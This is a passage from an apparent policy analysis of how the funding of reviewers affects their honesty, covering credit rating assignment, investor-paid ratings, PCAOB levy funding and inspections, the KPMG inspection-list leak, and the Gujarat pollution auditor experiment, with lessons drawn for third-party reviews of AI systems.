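Christopher Dodd, the Democratic senator in charge of the wider financial bill, thought the idea had merit but needed more study, according to a news report that Daily Kos quoted. The Dodd-Frank Act, which became law that July, largely reflected his view. Section 939F required the SEC to study the assignment of raters and report to Congress within two years. The SEC then had to set up a system that kept issuers from choosing the first rater, using Franken's design unless it found a better one. But this duty applied only as far as the SEC judged such a rule "necessary or appropriate", so the SEC could decide not to act.

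The SEC's report came out in December 2012, five months late. According to the law firm Orrick, it covered three options: an assignment system, changes to an existing rule on unsolicited ratings, and other ways of paying agencies. It recommended only that the SEC hold a roundtable. The SEC did so on 14 May 2013, with one panel for each option, according to its *Credit Ratings Roundtable* page. *SEC Convenes Foot-Dragging Roundtable on Rating Agency Reform* (Dayen, 2013), a hostile account, described a room full of industry representatives who warned that assignment would be slow and costly, unsettle the market and create new conflicts. The day before the roundtable, the American Securitization Forum, which represented the structured finance units of investment banks, had urged the SEC to improve its existing rules instead, according to MLex's *American Securitization Forum letter to SEC on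 prospective regulation of credit ratings* (2013).

The industry had in mind Rule 17g-5, an existing rule that the SEC had extended in 2009. An arranger that hires an agency to rate a structured security must post the data it gives that agency on a password-protected website. Other registered agencies can use the data to publish ratings that nobody ordered, and a strict one could show that the paid rating was too lenient. But Dayen reported that two years after the system started, no unhired agency had produced a rating. An unhired agency had little reason to produce one, since it would have worked for nothing and might have annoyed a bank that could hire it for the next deal.

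In August 2014 the SEC adopted further rules, mostly about conduct inside the agencies. They bar staff who sell ratings from helping to set them and require an agency to recheck earlier ratings if an analyst leaves to work for a company the analyst had rated. The rules left the choice of agency with issuers. The SEC's list of *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies*, which runs to April 2026, contains no later study of assignment.

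Ratings shopping had meanwhile resumed. Dayen cited a 2013 Bloomberg story about a deal backed by a Manhattan skyscraper. Fitch did not rate the deal, saying investors needed more protection, but Moody's and a newer agency, Kroll, gave it top grades. At the roundtable, Kroll's chief executive, Jules Kroll, accused the largest agencies of "selling themselves out just as they did before". Issuers also had more agencies to choose from, because the number of registered agencies had doubled to ten since 2006, partly because Congress had wanted more competition. The market nevertheless remained concentrated, with the three largest agencies taking 91% of the industry's revenue in 2024 (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

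More recent evidence suggests that agencies still favour profitable clients. Some corporate loans become more expensive after a downgrade. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, found that agencies were slower and less likely to downgrade companies when doing so would make such loans more expensive. The effect was stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients and continued after the agencies' legal settlements with the US government.

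### Would assignment have worked?

A lottery removes an agency's main reason to please an issuer, because the issuer can no longer give the next deal to someone else. It also removes the bias that arises even when every agency is honest. In the earlier complex-pool example, picking one of the two honest agencies at random would raise the average published loss from 7.2% to the true 10%. Arrangers would also find it harder to adjust a pool until it barely passed one agency's model, because they would not know in advance which agency would rate it.

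The right to buy extra ratings weakened this protection. An issuer disappointed by its first rating could look for a better second one, and the amendment relied on investors to care which rating came first. Investors who needed an AAA rating to satisfy a regulator might not have cared much.

Opponents had a more serious worry about accuracy. If each qualified agency gets a fixed share of the work, a careless agency earns as much as a careful one. To address this, the amendment let the Board give more assignments to agencies with better records.

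That answer depends on being able to measure accuracy before it is too late. Suppose a careful agency's AAA securities each have a 0.1% chance of failing in a year, and a lax agency's have a 0.5% chance. If each agency has rated 100 securities and failures are independent, the careful agency has a 90% chance of a year without failures and the lax one has a 61% chance. With 1,000 securities each, the lax agency's chance falls below 1%. But mortgage securities tended to fail together, so a thousand of them could all look sound until house prices fell. An evaluation in 2006 would probably have found little wrong with the agencies whose ratings collapsed a year later.

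The choice of measure could also distort ratings. If the Board counted only failures among highly rated securities, an agency could improve its score by rating everything low. The SEC's *Credit Ratings Roundtable Agenda* asked whether performance measures would have such side effects, and whether using them would count as interfering with the agencies' methods.

Assignment might also have moved work to weaker agencies. In 2011 the SEC estimated that the three largest agencies had issued about 94% of outstanding structured finance ratings, and no other agency had more than 4%. If all eight agencies registered to rate such securities had qualified for an equal lottery, the three largest would have received 37.5% of first ratings, and firms with almost no experience would have rated much of the rest. The Board could have turned away agencies without enough staff or skill, or given them fewer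 assignments at first, but either safeguard would have slowed the growth of new competitors.

Buyers might also treat an assigned rating as official. Congress asked the SEC to consider whether assignment would create moral hazard, with investors taking more risk because they thought the government stood behind the rating. The amendment required every first rating to carry a disclaimer that no federal agency had evaluated or approved it. That seems a weak remedy when the same government oversees the board that picks the rater, and the rest of Dodd-Frank was meant to make investors rely less on ratings.

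The Board's interests deserved more attention. Its investor majority might have resisted issuers, but some investors also wanted generous ratings. A body that assigns reviewers needs protection from the people who use the reviews as well as from the firms under review.

The net effect is unknown because the US never tried the system on ratings. However, random assignment was tested in a field trial among pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

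### Ratings that investors pay for

Another remedy is for investors, rather than issuers, to choose and pay the rating agency. A few small agencies still charge investors, and economists have compared their ratings with those that issuers pay for.

*Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compares Moody's with Rapid Ratings, an agency that sells subscriptions. Moody's ratings changed less often but were slower to reflect default risk, even after the study allowed for Moody's policy of avoiding frequent changes. Rapid Ratings also had better accuracy ratios, which measure how well an agency ranks companies that later default below those that don't. However, Rapid Ratings uses a statistical model of company accounts, so some of its advantage may come from its method rather than from who pays it.

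Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating*, asked whether an investor-paid agency also changes the behaviour of an issuer-paid one. The Egan-Jones Rating Company, which charged investors, began covering companies at different times, so Xia could compare S&P's ratings of the same company before and after Egan-Jones started covering it. The sample covered 588 companies and about 12,000 observations from July 1999 to the end of 2011, according to the CFA Institute's digest of the same title (2014). Xia used a standard model that estimates a company's chance of default as an outside measure of risk.

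S&P's ratings had tracked this measure only weakly, but they became three times as responsive to it once Egan-Jones began covering a company. Investors also reacted more strongly to S&P's downgrades in the three days around the announcement, which suggests that the downgrades contained more new information. The ratings seem to have improved only where Egan-Jones had given a lower rating than S&P, which fits Xia's explanation that S&P feared looking lenient beside a stricter rival. However, Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, and it may have started covering some just as their troubles were becoming visible to everyone. Xia used three further tests to separate the effect of coverage from such coincidences.

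Earlier research had found that competition from Fitch, which issuers pay, made ratings at Moody's and S&P less informative and more favorable to issuers. Whether competition improved ratings therefore depended on who paid the new agency. For AI reviews, this suggests that a fund or government could improve developer-paid work by paying for some second opinions, without replacing the first reviewer. But Egan-Jones could judge a company from its public accounts and share price, whereas a second AI reviewer would usually need the developer to grant access.

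Companies may also become more open. Li (2025) used the same staggered start of Egan-Jones's coverage and found that managers volunteered more bad news once coverage began, especially where issuer-paid agencies tended to inflate ratings.

The record of investor-paid ratings is less impressive than these results suggest. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones with three issuer-paid agencies and found that neither way of paying produced stricter or more accurate ratings in general. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* (2019) found that the lead of investor-paid ratings over issuer-paid ones shrank after 2002, when each type of agency began to anticipate the other's changes. Xia's result may explain part of this. If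 a strict rival makes S&P improve, a later comparison will show less difference between the two, even though the rival is still doing some good.

Investor-paid agencies have also remained small. Bongaerts (2019), in *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*, built a model in which their ratings are more accurate but never take over the market, partly because some investors benefit from ratings that others bought. The model implies that producing these ratings can make society worse off, since two agencies do much of the same work. However, it largely leaves out the benefit Xia measured, which is that the second rating improves the first.

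Investors who pay for ratings also have conflicts of interest. An investor who owns a company's bonds gains from a high rating, and one who has bet against them gains from a low one. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports that Sean Egan, the founder and main analyst of Egan-Jones, was told about a client's position at least three times. Opposing interests may cancel out when an agency has many subscribers, but a small agency can depend heavily on one large fund.

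The SEC has twice taken action against Egan-Jones. In January 2013 the firm and Egan settled charges that it had exaggerated its experience in its application to rate asset-backed and government securities, and that it had broken conflict-of-interest rules. They agreed to be barred from rating those securities as a registered agency for at least 18 months. In 2022 they settled a second case, in which the SEC found that Egan had helped set a client's rating while also taking part in selling to that client. This was an ordinary conflict between sales and analysis, which can arise whoever the customer is.

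### Compelled funding for stock research, 2003 to 2009

US regulators did try one scheme, for advice on shares, in which firms had to pay for outside opinions they did not choose. It was part of a $1.4 billion settlement that ten of the largest Wall Street brokerages agreed to in 2003, over charges that their analysts' recommendations had served their investment banking business. Two more firms joined later.

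Of this money, $432.5 million was for independent research, according to the SEC's *Federal Court Approves Global Research Analyst Settlement*. For five years, each brokerage had to give its customers reports from at least three outside research firms, as *Global Billion Dollar Settlement* explains. A separate consultant for each brokerage made the final decision on which research to buy. The SEC's 2004 list of the consultants selected notes that each had to be acceptable to the SEC's staff, the New York attorney general and other regulators, so a brokerage could not simply install a friendly one.

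The settlement's independent research reports began to reach investors in July 2004, but few people read them. Ten brokerages had spent nearly $74 million on the research by mid-2005, according to a press report quoted in Crossing Wall Street's *The $74 Million Research That No One Wants*. At Lehman Brothers, less than 1% of website hits were for independent research. The same blog's *Independent Research and Blogs* reported that 408 people visited the research on Goldman Sachs's site in one month. Poor publicity was partly to blame, since 40% of the investors in an April 2005 poll, reported by Investment Executive, had never heard of the settlement. The settlement had changed who chose the research and provided money for it, but neither gave investors a reason to use it. Required AI reviews could go unread in the same way unless a regulator, insurer or customer has to act on them.

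The settlement may still have improved the brokerages' own advice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the evidence in 2012 and found that the settlement and related rules had coincided with better stock recommendations. Those reforms also separated analysts from investment bankers, so the improvement is weak evidence of the value of the purchased research.

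Close to 60 research firms had received settlement money, although fewer than six got most of it, according to Integrity Research's *Indy Prepares for Post Settlement Life By Giving Away Research*. When the obligation ended in the summer of 2009, many were still looking for other income. One, the London firm IIIR, had put its reports on nearly 400 companies online for free to attract business. Cooley's *Independent Analyst Research Fades* cited a forecast that spending on independent research would fall by 24% that year. The financial crisis was also forcing customers to cut costs, so the end of the settlement cannot account for the whole drop. John Eade, president of the research firm Argus, told Time that the business was moving away from ratings and reports towards services such as expert networks and meetings with analysts, little of which reached individual investors.

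## The PCAOB: a fee-funded regulator over auditors still paid by their clients

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a private nonprofit body that the US Congress created in 2002 to inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies. A compulsory levy funds the PCAOB, but each company still pays its own auditor directly. AI reviewers would correspond to the auditors, so the PCAOB is not a precedent for paying reviewers out of a levy.

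The nearest equivalent in AI would be for developers to keep hiring their own reviewers while a levy-funded body re-examined a sample of the reviews. Company auditing has worked this way for more than twenty years, so researchers have been able to test whether the inspections help.

### Enron, Arthur Andersen and the law of 2002

Enron, a Texas energy company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated several years of profits by more than $500 million. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen's partners met in February 2001 to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed the possibility that the fees would reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. A month later, Enron complained about Carl Bass,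 an in-house expert at Andersen who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, and Andersen took him off Enron matters. Banks had got analysts moved at Moody's in much the same way.

In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and nearly all its staff. In the reporting condition from the first section, P is the loss from exposure. For Andersen, P turned out to be the entire firm, and even that had not made the partners on the Enron account speak up.

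Until then, American audit firms had mostly overseen one another, with large firms reviewing each other's work under a Public Oversight Board that the profession funded voluntarily. Deloitte reviewed Andersen in 2001 and gave it a clean result. When the SEC asked the board in 2000 to check whether firms were obeying independence rules, the accountants' professional association said it would not pay for the work. Contributors to a voluntary AI fund like the one Koivula and Tlaie proposed could likewise refuse to pay for an inquiry they disliked, unless they had committed the money in advance.

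Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, shortly after an even larger fraud came to light at WorldCom, another Andersen client. The Act created the PCAOB and changed the relationship between companies and their auditors. An *audit committee*, made up of directors independent of management, must now hire, pay and oversee the auditor. Auditors may no longer sell their audit clients services such as bookkeeping or the design of accounting systems, although they may still give tax advice if the committee approves it. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years. If someone from the audit team becomes the client's chief financial officer, the firm generally cannot audit that client for the next year.

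Audit committees have taken over part of the choice of auditor from the managers whose figures the auditor checks, but the choice is still made inside the company, and managers keep some influence. In *Who's Really in Charge?*, Beck and Mauldin (2014) studied audit fees during the recession that followed the 2008 crisis and found larger fee cuts where the chief financial officer was powerful relative to the audit committee. An audit firm can also keep a client indefinitely, though an individual partner cannot. In 2011 the PCAOB raised the idea of requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, but it dropped the idea after the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 in 2013 to forbid such a requirement. The European Union has required rotation since 2016, generally after ten years.

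### How the accounting support fee works

The levy is called the *accounting support fee*. Its size depends on the PCAOB's budget, which the SEC must approve each year. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) describes the process for the 2026 budget. The PCAOB described its plans to the SEC in March 2025, received general guidance, and then submitted a preliminary budget. The SEC's staff reviewed it, and in November the SEC replied with a "passback" letter. The board adopted a budget on 19 December, and the SEC approved it on 22 January 2026.

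That budget was $362.1 million, and the fee was to raise $306.0 million of it (Ho, 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*). Listed companies and investment funds owed $280.3 million of the fee, and brokers and dealers owed $25.7 million. Unspent money from the previous year covered part of the rest of the budget.

Audit firms pay a separate charge instead of the accounting support fee. The PCAOB's *Annual Fee* describes this charge as enough to cover the cost of processing the firms' annual reports. Most of the PCAOB's income therefore comes from the inspected firms' clients, and very little from the firms themselves.

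PCAOB's *Section 7. Funding* sets out how the board divides the bill. A company owes a share if its average market value over the previous calendar year was above $75 million. An investment fund owes one if its average value was above $500 million, but the formula counts only a tenth of that value. Smaller companies and funds owe nothing. Everyone else pays

company's share = total fee for companies and funds × (company's average market value ÷ total counted market value)

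A company's share for 2026 depends on the total market value for 2025. Siblis Research's *Total market value of the U.S. stock market* (2026) puts the value of US-based listed companies at $62.8 trillion in the middle of 2025 and $69.0 trillion at the end, so $65 trillion is a reasonable guess at the average. A company worth $10 billion would then owe $280.3 million × ($10 billion ÷ $65 trillion), or about $43,100. The true figure is probably a little lower, because the $65 trillion leaves out foreign companies and investment funds that also pay. With a total of $75 trillion, the company would owe about $37,400.

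| Payer, by average value in 2025 | Value the formula counts | Approximate share for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company, $50 million | None | $0 |
| Company, $100 million | $100 million | $400 |
| Investment fund, $10 billion | $1 billion | $4,300 |
| Company, $10 billion | $10 billion | $43,100 |
| Company, $3 trillion | $3 trillion | $12.9 million |

A company worth $10 billion will often pay its auditor several million dollars a year, so inspection adds perhaps 1% to the bill. Even the $3 trillion company supplies less than 5% of the PCAOB's fee income. A levy on frontier AI developers would have far fewer payers. Some AI proposals address this problem by capping the share of a reviewer's revenue that may come from one company.

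Payment is due 30 days after the PCAOB sends the invoice, and interest then runs at 6% a year. On $43,100, two months' delay would cost about $425, which is too little to put much pressure on a company of that size. The stronger sanction is that an auditor may not sign a clean opinion on the accounts of a company with an overdue fee. The one exception is for a company that needs the opinion for an SEC filing or to issue securities, but it lasts only 15 business days and can be used once for each year's fee. After 90 days the PCAOB can report the company to the SEC, and the PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee* states that failure to pay is a violation of law.

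A company can petition the board to correct its share of the fee, but only over its classification or how the share was calculated. It cannot withhold payment because it dislikes an inspection. The board also has no financial reason to find fault, because Sarbanes-Oxley directs the fines it collects to scholarships for accounting students.

### The accounting standard-setter

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the accounting rules that American companies follow. Before 2002, its money came from publication sales and voluntary contributions, many of them from the companies and audit firms that had to use its rules. A contributor might hope to get access in return. When the new international standard-setter asked Enron for a donation in 2001, Andersen's lead partner on the Enron account wrote in an email that Enron wanted to know whether the money would bring it any formal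 or informal access to the process.

Sarbanes-Oxley gave FASB its own compulsory fee. The PCAOB collects it using the same formula based on market value, according to the PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The SEC reviews the amount each year, and in March 2026 it found the 2026 fee fair and reasonable, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps FASB Accounting Fees Steady for 2026* (2026).

FASB's fight over stock options allows a rough comparison of the two ways of funding it. In the early 1990s it proposed that companies deduct from their profits the cost of options they gave employees. Companies objected, the Senate condemned the plan by 88 votes to 9 in 1994, and FASB settled for requiring them to disclose the cost. It tried again in 2004, when the fee was funding it. The House voted 312 to 111 to block most of the rule, but the Senate did not act, and FASB went ahead. Secure funding may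 have helped, but the scandals had also made it much harder to defend flattering accounts.

The fee did not protect FASB from congressional pressure during the financial crisis. At a hearing in March 2009, members of a House subcommittee told FASB's chairman to relax the rules that made banks value their assets at depressed market prices, and threatened to legislate if he did not. FASB eased the rules three weeks later.

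### Whether inspection improves audits

PCAOB inspectors choose a sample of a firm's audits, read the working papers and question the staff. Their main finding is a *Part I.A deficiency*, which means the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and smaller ones at least once every three years. It publishes its reports without the clients' names, and keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

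Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016) compares auditors of foreign companies listed in the US. These auditors all had to register with the PCAOB, but some countries, including China, refused to let its inspectors in. Auditors open to inspection more often issued going-concern warnings and reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also had fewer signs that managers had manipulated profits. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began, so a lasting difference between the countries is less likely to explain the result.

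Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, studied auditors who were all subject to inspection. Auditors of larger companies must give an opinion on the client's internal controls, the checks meant to keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. In 2010 inspectors looked at 309 of these audits at the largest firms and judged that 46 (15%) lacked enough evidence. DeFond and Lennox compared such criticism across firms and years, and found that when inspectors identified more faults in a firm's control audits, the firm later gave more clients an adverse opinion on their controls.

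The increase in adverse opinions included clients whose accounts were in fact misstated, which suggests that the auditors were not just being defensive. Audit fees also rose, a sign that the firms were doing more work and that inspection costs companies more than the levy.

Investors seem to have noticed the change. In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) used differences in when inspections began to affect companies, and found that share prices reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor was under the new regime. Some of the benefit may also have come from auditors leaving the market. DeFond and Lennox (2011) counted more than 600 small audit firms that stopped auditing listed companies between 2001 and 2008, and found that they had generally been worse than the firms that took over their clients.

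The invented reviewer from the first section helps explain how inspection could work even though the client still pays. Silence cost that reviewer less than reporting. Suppose an inspector doubles the chance of exposure to 10%. Silence now costs $0.5 million on average, still less than the $0.6 million cost of reporting. If a ban on consulting also cuts the client's value by a third, reporting costs only $0.4 million and the reviewer speaks up, which neither reform would have achieved alone.

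All this research compares inspected auditors with uninspected or less criticised ones, and the client paid the auditor in every case. It is good evidence for adding inspection to an issuer-pays system, but it cannot show whether the PCAOB would do better by hiring the auditors itself.

A 2020 law, not the levy, got PCAOB inspectors into China. It threatened to ban US trading in the shares of companies whose auditors the PCAOB could not inspect, and China allowed inspections in 2022. Inspectors then examined eight audits by KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm, and found deficiencies in seven.

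### What deficiency rates can and cannot show

The largest firms' latest PCAOB inspection results are their best in years. The table combines figures for the six biggest US firms from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). The first four, known as the Big Four, audit companies that make up about 80% of the market's value.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
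|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young (EY) | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

KPMG's 13% deficiency rate covers only the audits inspected. Inspectors choose mostly audits they consider risky, so the rate across all of the firm's audits could be lower. Small differences between firms also mean little. Inspectors reviewed 64 audits at each of the Big Four, so KPMG had about eight deficient audits and Deloitte about three, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

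A deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean the accounts are false, either. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), by the audit industry's own association, the Center for Audit Quality, reports that only one of the 312 audits reviewed at these six firms in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. That is a fair reason not to equate a deficiency with fraud, but it is a weaker defence of the audits, because a skipped test was still necessary even if the client turns out to be honest.

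Changes in the deficiency rate over time are the hardest to interpret, because the rate depends on how strict the inspectors are as well as how good the audits are. The Big Four's combined rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. In 2025 it was 8%.

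CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) argues that the latest drop is suspicious. A drop that large would happen by chance about once in 14,000 tries, so the audits, the inspections or the regulator's attitude must have changed. The reports came out in August 2026, more than four months later in the year than the previous set, and the board approved them over nine weeks instead of on a single day. The post suggests, while acknowledging that this is speculation, that some firms may have persuaded the board to remove findings from the drafts. The law allows firms to contest a draft and keeps the whole exchange confidential.

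Some of the evidence points the other way. Rates were already falling in 2024, under the previous leadership, and the acting chair had announced good preliminary results for 2025 before the new members arrived. Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms* notes that those members were not in office during the inspections, although they were in office to approve the reports. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

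The wider results do not settle whether audits improved or inspectors became more lenient. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, reports that the rate for all firms fell from 38% to 23%, so the improvement was not limited to the Big Four. But the rate for foreign firms in the big international networks rose slightly, from 24% to 26%, which would be unexpected if inspectors had been lenient with everyone. The most likely explanation may be a real improvement, perhaps combined with some leniency, but outsiders cannot measure either. An independent re-inspection of a few dozen of the same audits would help.

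### The KPMG leak

Audit firms care enough about these rates that senior people at KPMG cheated. The firm had been doing badly in inspections when it hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB in 2015. Sweet brought confidential documents, including a list of the KPMG audits that inspectors planned to review that year. Cynthia Holder, a former colleague still at the PCAOB, passed him more information and later joined KPMG. Jeffrey Wada, another PCAOB employee, supplied lists for the next two years while hoping for a job at the firm.

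In 2016 KPMG partners used a list of audits due for inspection to revisit those audits and fill gaps in the files before the inspectors arrived. The scheme ended in early 2017, after a partner was told that her audit was on the list and reported the tip. KPMG informed the authorities and dismissed those involved. In 2019 a jury convicted Wada and David Middendorf, one of the firm's most senior audit partners, of fraud, but the courts later threw out the convictions after other rulings narrowed what counts as property in such cases. KPMG paid $50 million to settle with the SEC, partly over separate cheating by its staff on training exams.

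Inspection works partly because auditors do not know which audits will be inspected. A firm that gets the list in advance can perfect those files and neglect the rest, where problems are then very unlikely to be found. Its deficiency rate will fall even if its audits are no better overall.

The levy kept the PCAOB's income independent of its findings, but it offered no protection here because KPMG influenced the PCAOB's employees. Inspectors had their own careers to consider, and the firms they inspected were the obvious employers for people with their skills. Bak-Coleman's hypothetical evaluator, who gets a job offer from the AI company halfway through a review, is in the same position.

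### Pressure from politicians

The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five members, and Sarbanes-Oxley requires exactly two of them to be current or former certified accountants, to stop the profession from dominating the board. Congress also meant to protect members from political pressure by letting the SEC remove them only for good cause. But the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010, in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB*, and the SEC can now dismiss members at will. The SEC replaced the whole board after Donald Trump's first election and most of it again in 2021 under Joe Biden.

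In May 2025 the House passed a huge tax and spending bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC. The Senate removed that provision. Project 2025, a conservative plan for Trump's second term, had already recommended abolishing the PCAOB, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

The SEC could also change the board by less drastic means. Erica Williams, the board's chair since 2022, was forced out in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The SEC then advertised five board seats while some were still filled. CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026) reports that the head of the accountants' professional association took this as a clear sign that the remaining members would go. All but one of them later left. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor, according to JD Supra's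 *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. In 2026, EY's report was the last of the Big Four's that the board approved, and it showed the largest improvement. No public evidence suggests that Logothetis influenced the report, but the coincidence does not help the board look independent.

The PCAOB's budget came under the same control. It fell by 9.4% in 2026, and the fee fell from $375.9 million to $306 million. In his *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*, acting chair George Botic said that the chair's salary would fall by 52% and other members' by 42%, and that the staff would shrink from 864 to 817. He was satisfied that the PCAOB could still do its job, and noted that it had already been spending about 6% less than its 2025 budget allowed. Umesh (2026) reported in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* that the board had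 voted in November 2026 to cut the budget further, to $350 million for 2027, which still needed the SEC's approval.

Automatic cuts to federal spending apply to the PCAOB even though it is funded by companies rather than taxes. According to the SEC's order, the White House budget office required the PCAOB to set aside 5.7% of its 2026 budget, or $20.6 million, until 2027. The SEC's chairman has argued that the fee "functions as a tax" on companies, in a statement republished by Mondo Visione. He has a point, since companies cannot refuse to pay it, and someone accountable to the public should presumably control its size. But whoever controls a regulator's budget can also use that control to discourage work they dislike.

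Enforcement has already weakened. The PCAOB completed 37 disciplinary cases in 2025, down 27% from 2024 and the fewest since 2021, and penalties fell by half to $17.6 million (Cornerstone Research, *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*). Most of the cases were finished before Williams left. In 2026 the board proposed dropping a rule, adopted in 2024, that would have required the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). It also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

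New leaders may have honest reasons for such changes, and voters are entitled to a government that regulates less. Inspections have been harder to cut, because the law sets how often the PCAOB must inspect each firm. Its staff still examined parts of 780 audits in 2025.

The levy has protected the PCAOB from financial pressure by audit firms, as intended. No firm can cut its income by objecting to a report, the way the profession cut the old Public Oversight Board's in 2000. The levy gives much less protection from politicians, who decide who runs the PCAOB, how much it may collect and whether it exists. Audit firms can lobby those politicians. In July 2026 the law firm King & Spalding advised that there had "never been a better time" for firms to challenge inspection findings successfully, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

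An AI levy would need to protect both the reviewer's budget and the people in charge. Congress could write the fee formula into law and set the budget for several years at a time, so that a single unpopular finding would not put the next year's money at risk. It could also set a minimum number of reviews, the part of the PCAOB's work that has held up best. Protecting the people in charge is harder, at least in the US, where the courts have been reluctant to let Congress shield officials from dismissal. Levies can also leave a regulator dependent on the industry when firms can choose their supervisor, as American savings banks could before 2008.

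## Pollution auditors in Gujarat and other tests of whether the payer changes the findings

The auditors whom the PCAOB inspects all work for clients who hired them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when somebody else does the hiring. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, to take the choice of auditor away from a random half of the factories in their sample. Independent teams then measured the pollution again. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. However, payment was only one of several things the experiment changed at once.

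### How the old system produced false reports

Gujarat's audits began after farmers sued the state in 1995 for failing to stop the dumping of industrial waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. The High Court ordered yearly audits of highly polluting plants, in addition to the board's own inspections. The board was responsible for about 20,000 plants and had too few staff to inspect them all.

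An auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the board. The plant chose and paid the auditor. The court had tried to limit this conflict of interest. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could bar auditors who filed false reports. A plant that filed no report risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

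Audit prices strongly suggested that these safeguards were failing. Taking the samples and having a laboratory analyse them would have cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800) at a typical textile plant. Plants reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, and people on both sides of the market told the economists that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported. The board considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Industry had gone to court to get the audits abolished, arguing that the board never followed them up.

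### The experiment

The study covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 the economists placed 233 of the plants in a reformed system for two years and left the other 240 in the old one.

Each plant in the reformed system had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. The pool held money raised for the study, so it was closer to a research grant than a levy on polluters.

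The researchers also arranged *backchecks*, second measurements that test whether a reviewer's report was true. Staff from engineering colleges visited a random 20% of the sites unannounced and measured the same pollutants at the same spots, typically ten days after the auditor. Auditors knew the chance of a backcheck but not which sites would be chosen. The colleges were certified to audit only a more polluting class of plant, so they did not compete with these auditors for work.

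In the second year, pay depended on accuracy: the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the backcheck reading for each pollutant from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the backcheck readings, which put all the pollutants on one scale. They averaged the scores for water and for air separately, then averaged those two figures. An auditor whose readings matched the backchecks exactly scored zero.

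To compare the two systems, the researchers had the colleges visit plants in both groups near the end of the second year. No one had told auditors in the old system that their work might be checked.

### What the backchecks revealed

The false reporting is clearest in the readings for airborne dust, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the old system reported that 93% of plants were within the limit and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of it. The backchecks found 59% of plants over the limit and only 19% in that band.

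The colleges did not find the same cluster of readings just under the limit, as they would have if plants had been cleaning up just enough to pass. The auditors also failed to record that some plants were very clean. They had apparently been writing down a safe number instead of measuring.

| Measure | Plant hires the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
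| Backcheck dust readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| False reports of compliance, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
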